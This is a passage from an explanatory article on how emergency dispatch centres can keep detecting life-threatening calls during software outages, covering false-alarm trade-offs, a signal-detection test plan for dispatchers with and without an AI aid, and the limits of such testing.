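During an outage, a team can catch more emergencies without becoming more skilled if it raises the alarm more readily. With the same d′ of 1.645, people who accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% catch 78.9% of emergencies instead of 50%. In the simulation, this change could let the organisation with the best checker catch 50.6% of emergencies at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%.

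Suppose 200 calls come in while the software is down, and 20 of them are life-threatening. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, dispatchers recognise 10 of the 20 and send urgent help to 9 people who don't need it. At 20%, they recognise about 16 and send urgent help to 36 people who don't need it. About six more patients get a fast response, and 27 more ambulances go out unnecessarily.

A centre with spare crews should probably accept the unnecessary journeys. On New Year's Eve, they could delay help for the 16 patients whom dispatchers did recognise, so a clinician could instead phone back callers whose cases are unclear. The centre needs to choose its rule before an outage, and staff need to practise with it, because a dispatcher who has spent a year avoiding false alarms may find it hard to start accepting them.

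### A test for a crisis team

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that people who perform well with assistance may not later perform well independently, so a centre has to test its team both with the aid and without it. The plan below adapts the measurements Gan and Gan propose to a centre with ten dispatchers. Nobody seems to have tried it in a dispatch centre.

1. **Choose one task and a target.** For example, dispatchers must recognise at least half of the life-threatening calls within 90 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.
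2. **Collect 200 recorded calls that nobody in the team has heard.** Half should be life-threatening. Experts from outside the team agree on the right answers beforehand. Some calls should resemble those that an outage would bring, such as calls during a storm.
3. **Divide the calls.** Each dispatcher judges 20 without the aid and a different 20 with it, so that the team judges every call once each way. Half of the dispatchers start without the aid.
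4. **Time every judgement.** If a dispatcher recognises a life-threatening call after the limit, count it as a miss. The formula for d′ doesn't otherwise take account of speed.
5. **Score the aid alone on the same 200 calls.**
6. **Repeat the test with new calls.** Start before the aid arrives, if possible, then test every six months, and record how much each person has worked without the aid in between.

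At two minutes a call, this takes each dispatcher 80 minutes. Collecting the calls and agreeing on the answers will take far longer, so neighbouring centres could share one set.

Tests with fewer than 200 calls are very imprecise. Even with 100 life-threatening calls, 100 ordinary ones and the results in the example, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so the true hit rate at 5% false alarms could plausibly be from 31% to 69%. That is precise enough to show that a team is far from catching 90%, but not to detect a slight decline since the last test. With 400 ordinary calls instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms. If a lone emergency manager judged 20 calls of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.55. The result would be almost useless as a measurement, though she might still learn from her mistakes.

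Pooling the judgements of ten people gives a usable average for the team, but it can hide one dispatcher who misses nearly everything. The centre would need to follow up by giving anyone with a very low score more calls to judge.

The aid's own score helps to explain why results change:

| What changes between tests | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The team gets worse without the aid but not with it | Skills are fading and the aid hides it | Add unaided practice |
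| The aid alone gets worse | An update, or new kinds of call that it handles badly | Stop relying on it for those calls and contact the supplier |
| The team gets worse with the aid, though neither the team alone nor the aid alone does | People follow it too readily or ignore it | Let them see it fail, then see it work |
| Correct judgements take longer without the aid | Staff still know what to do but are out of practice | Practise against the clock |

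Gan and Gan offer a more exact check for aids that give a graded score rather than a simple warning. If people use all of the aid's evidence, and it doesn't overlap with their own, then

(d′ with the aid)² = (d′ without it)² + (d′ of the aid alone)²

A team with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.645 alone and an aid with 2.5 should reach 2.99 together, and catch 91% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If they reach only 2.6, they catch 83% at the same false-alarm rate. The shortfall may arise because the people and the aid notice the same things, or because the people defer to the aid. With 200 calls, it could also be chance, so the centre should check whether it recurs before changing the training.

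Repeated tests can also provide the loss rate for the reserve formula. Suppose a team's skill, measured as the square of d′ minus the baseline, falls from 4.0 to 3.2 over six months in which people hardly practised. The team has then kept 80% of its skill. One pair of tests gives only a rough loss rate, but after a few years of testing the centre would no longer have to rely on an estimate from students in a simulator. The formula also needs the delay before new training helps, which the centre can get from records of how long recruits take to become competent.

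### What these tests miss

Testing dispatchers individually on recordings doesn't show whether they pass on what they hear, whether two of them send crews to the same fire, or whether anyone orders the switch to paper. It also doesn't show how quickly they can work out where the ambulances are after the software freezes. Gan and Gan's model leaves out coordination and awareness of the current situation. A centre could have an excellent d′ and still fail the flood exercise, so it needs both individual tests and team exercises.

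Planted errors test only whether people catch the kinds of errors that trainers thought to plant. A team tested on heart attacks and house fires might do badly in its first chemical attack. Trainers should add unfamiliar cases, but they can include only emergencies they can imagine.

As in any exercise, people know they are being tested. Dispatchers also can't question a recording, so those who are good at getting frightened callers to describe what they see will score too low. Simulated callers could answer questions, but the centre would then have to check that every dispatcher gets an equally difficult call.
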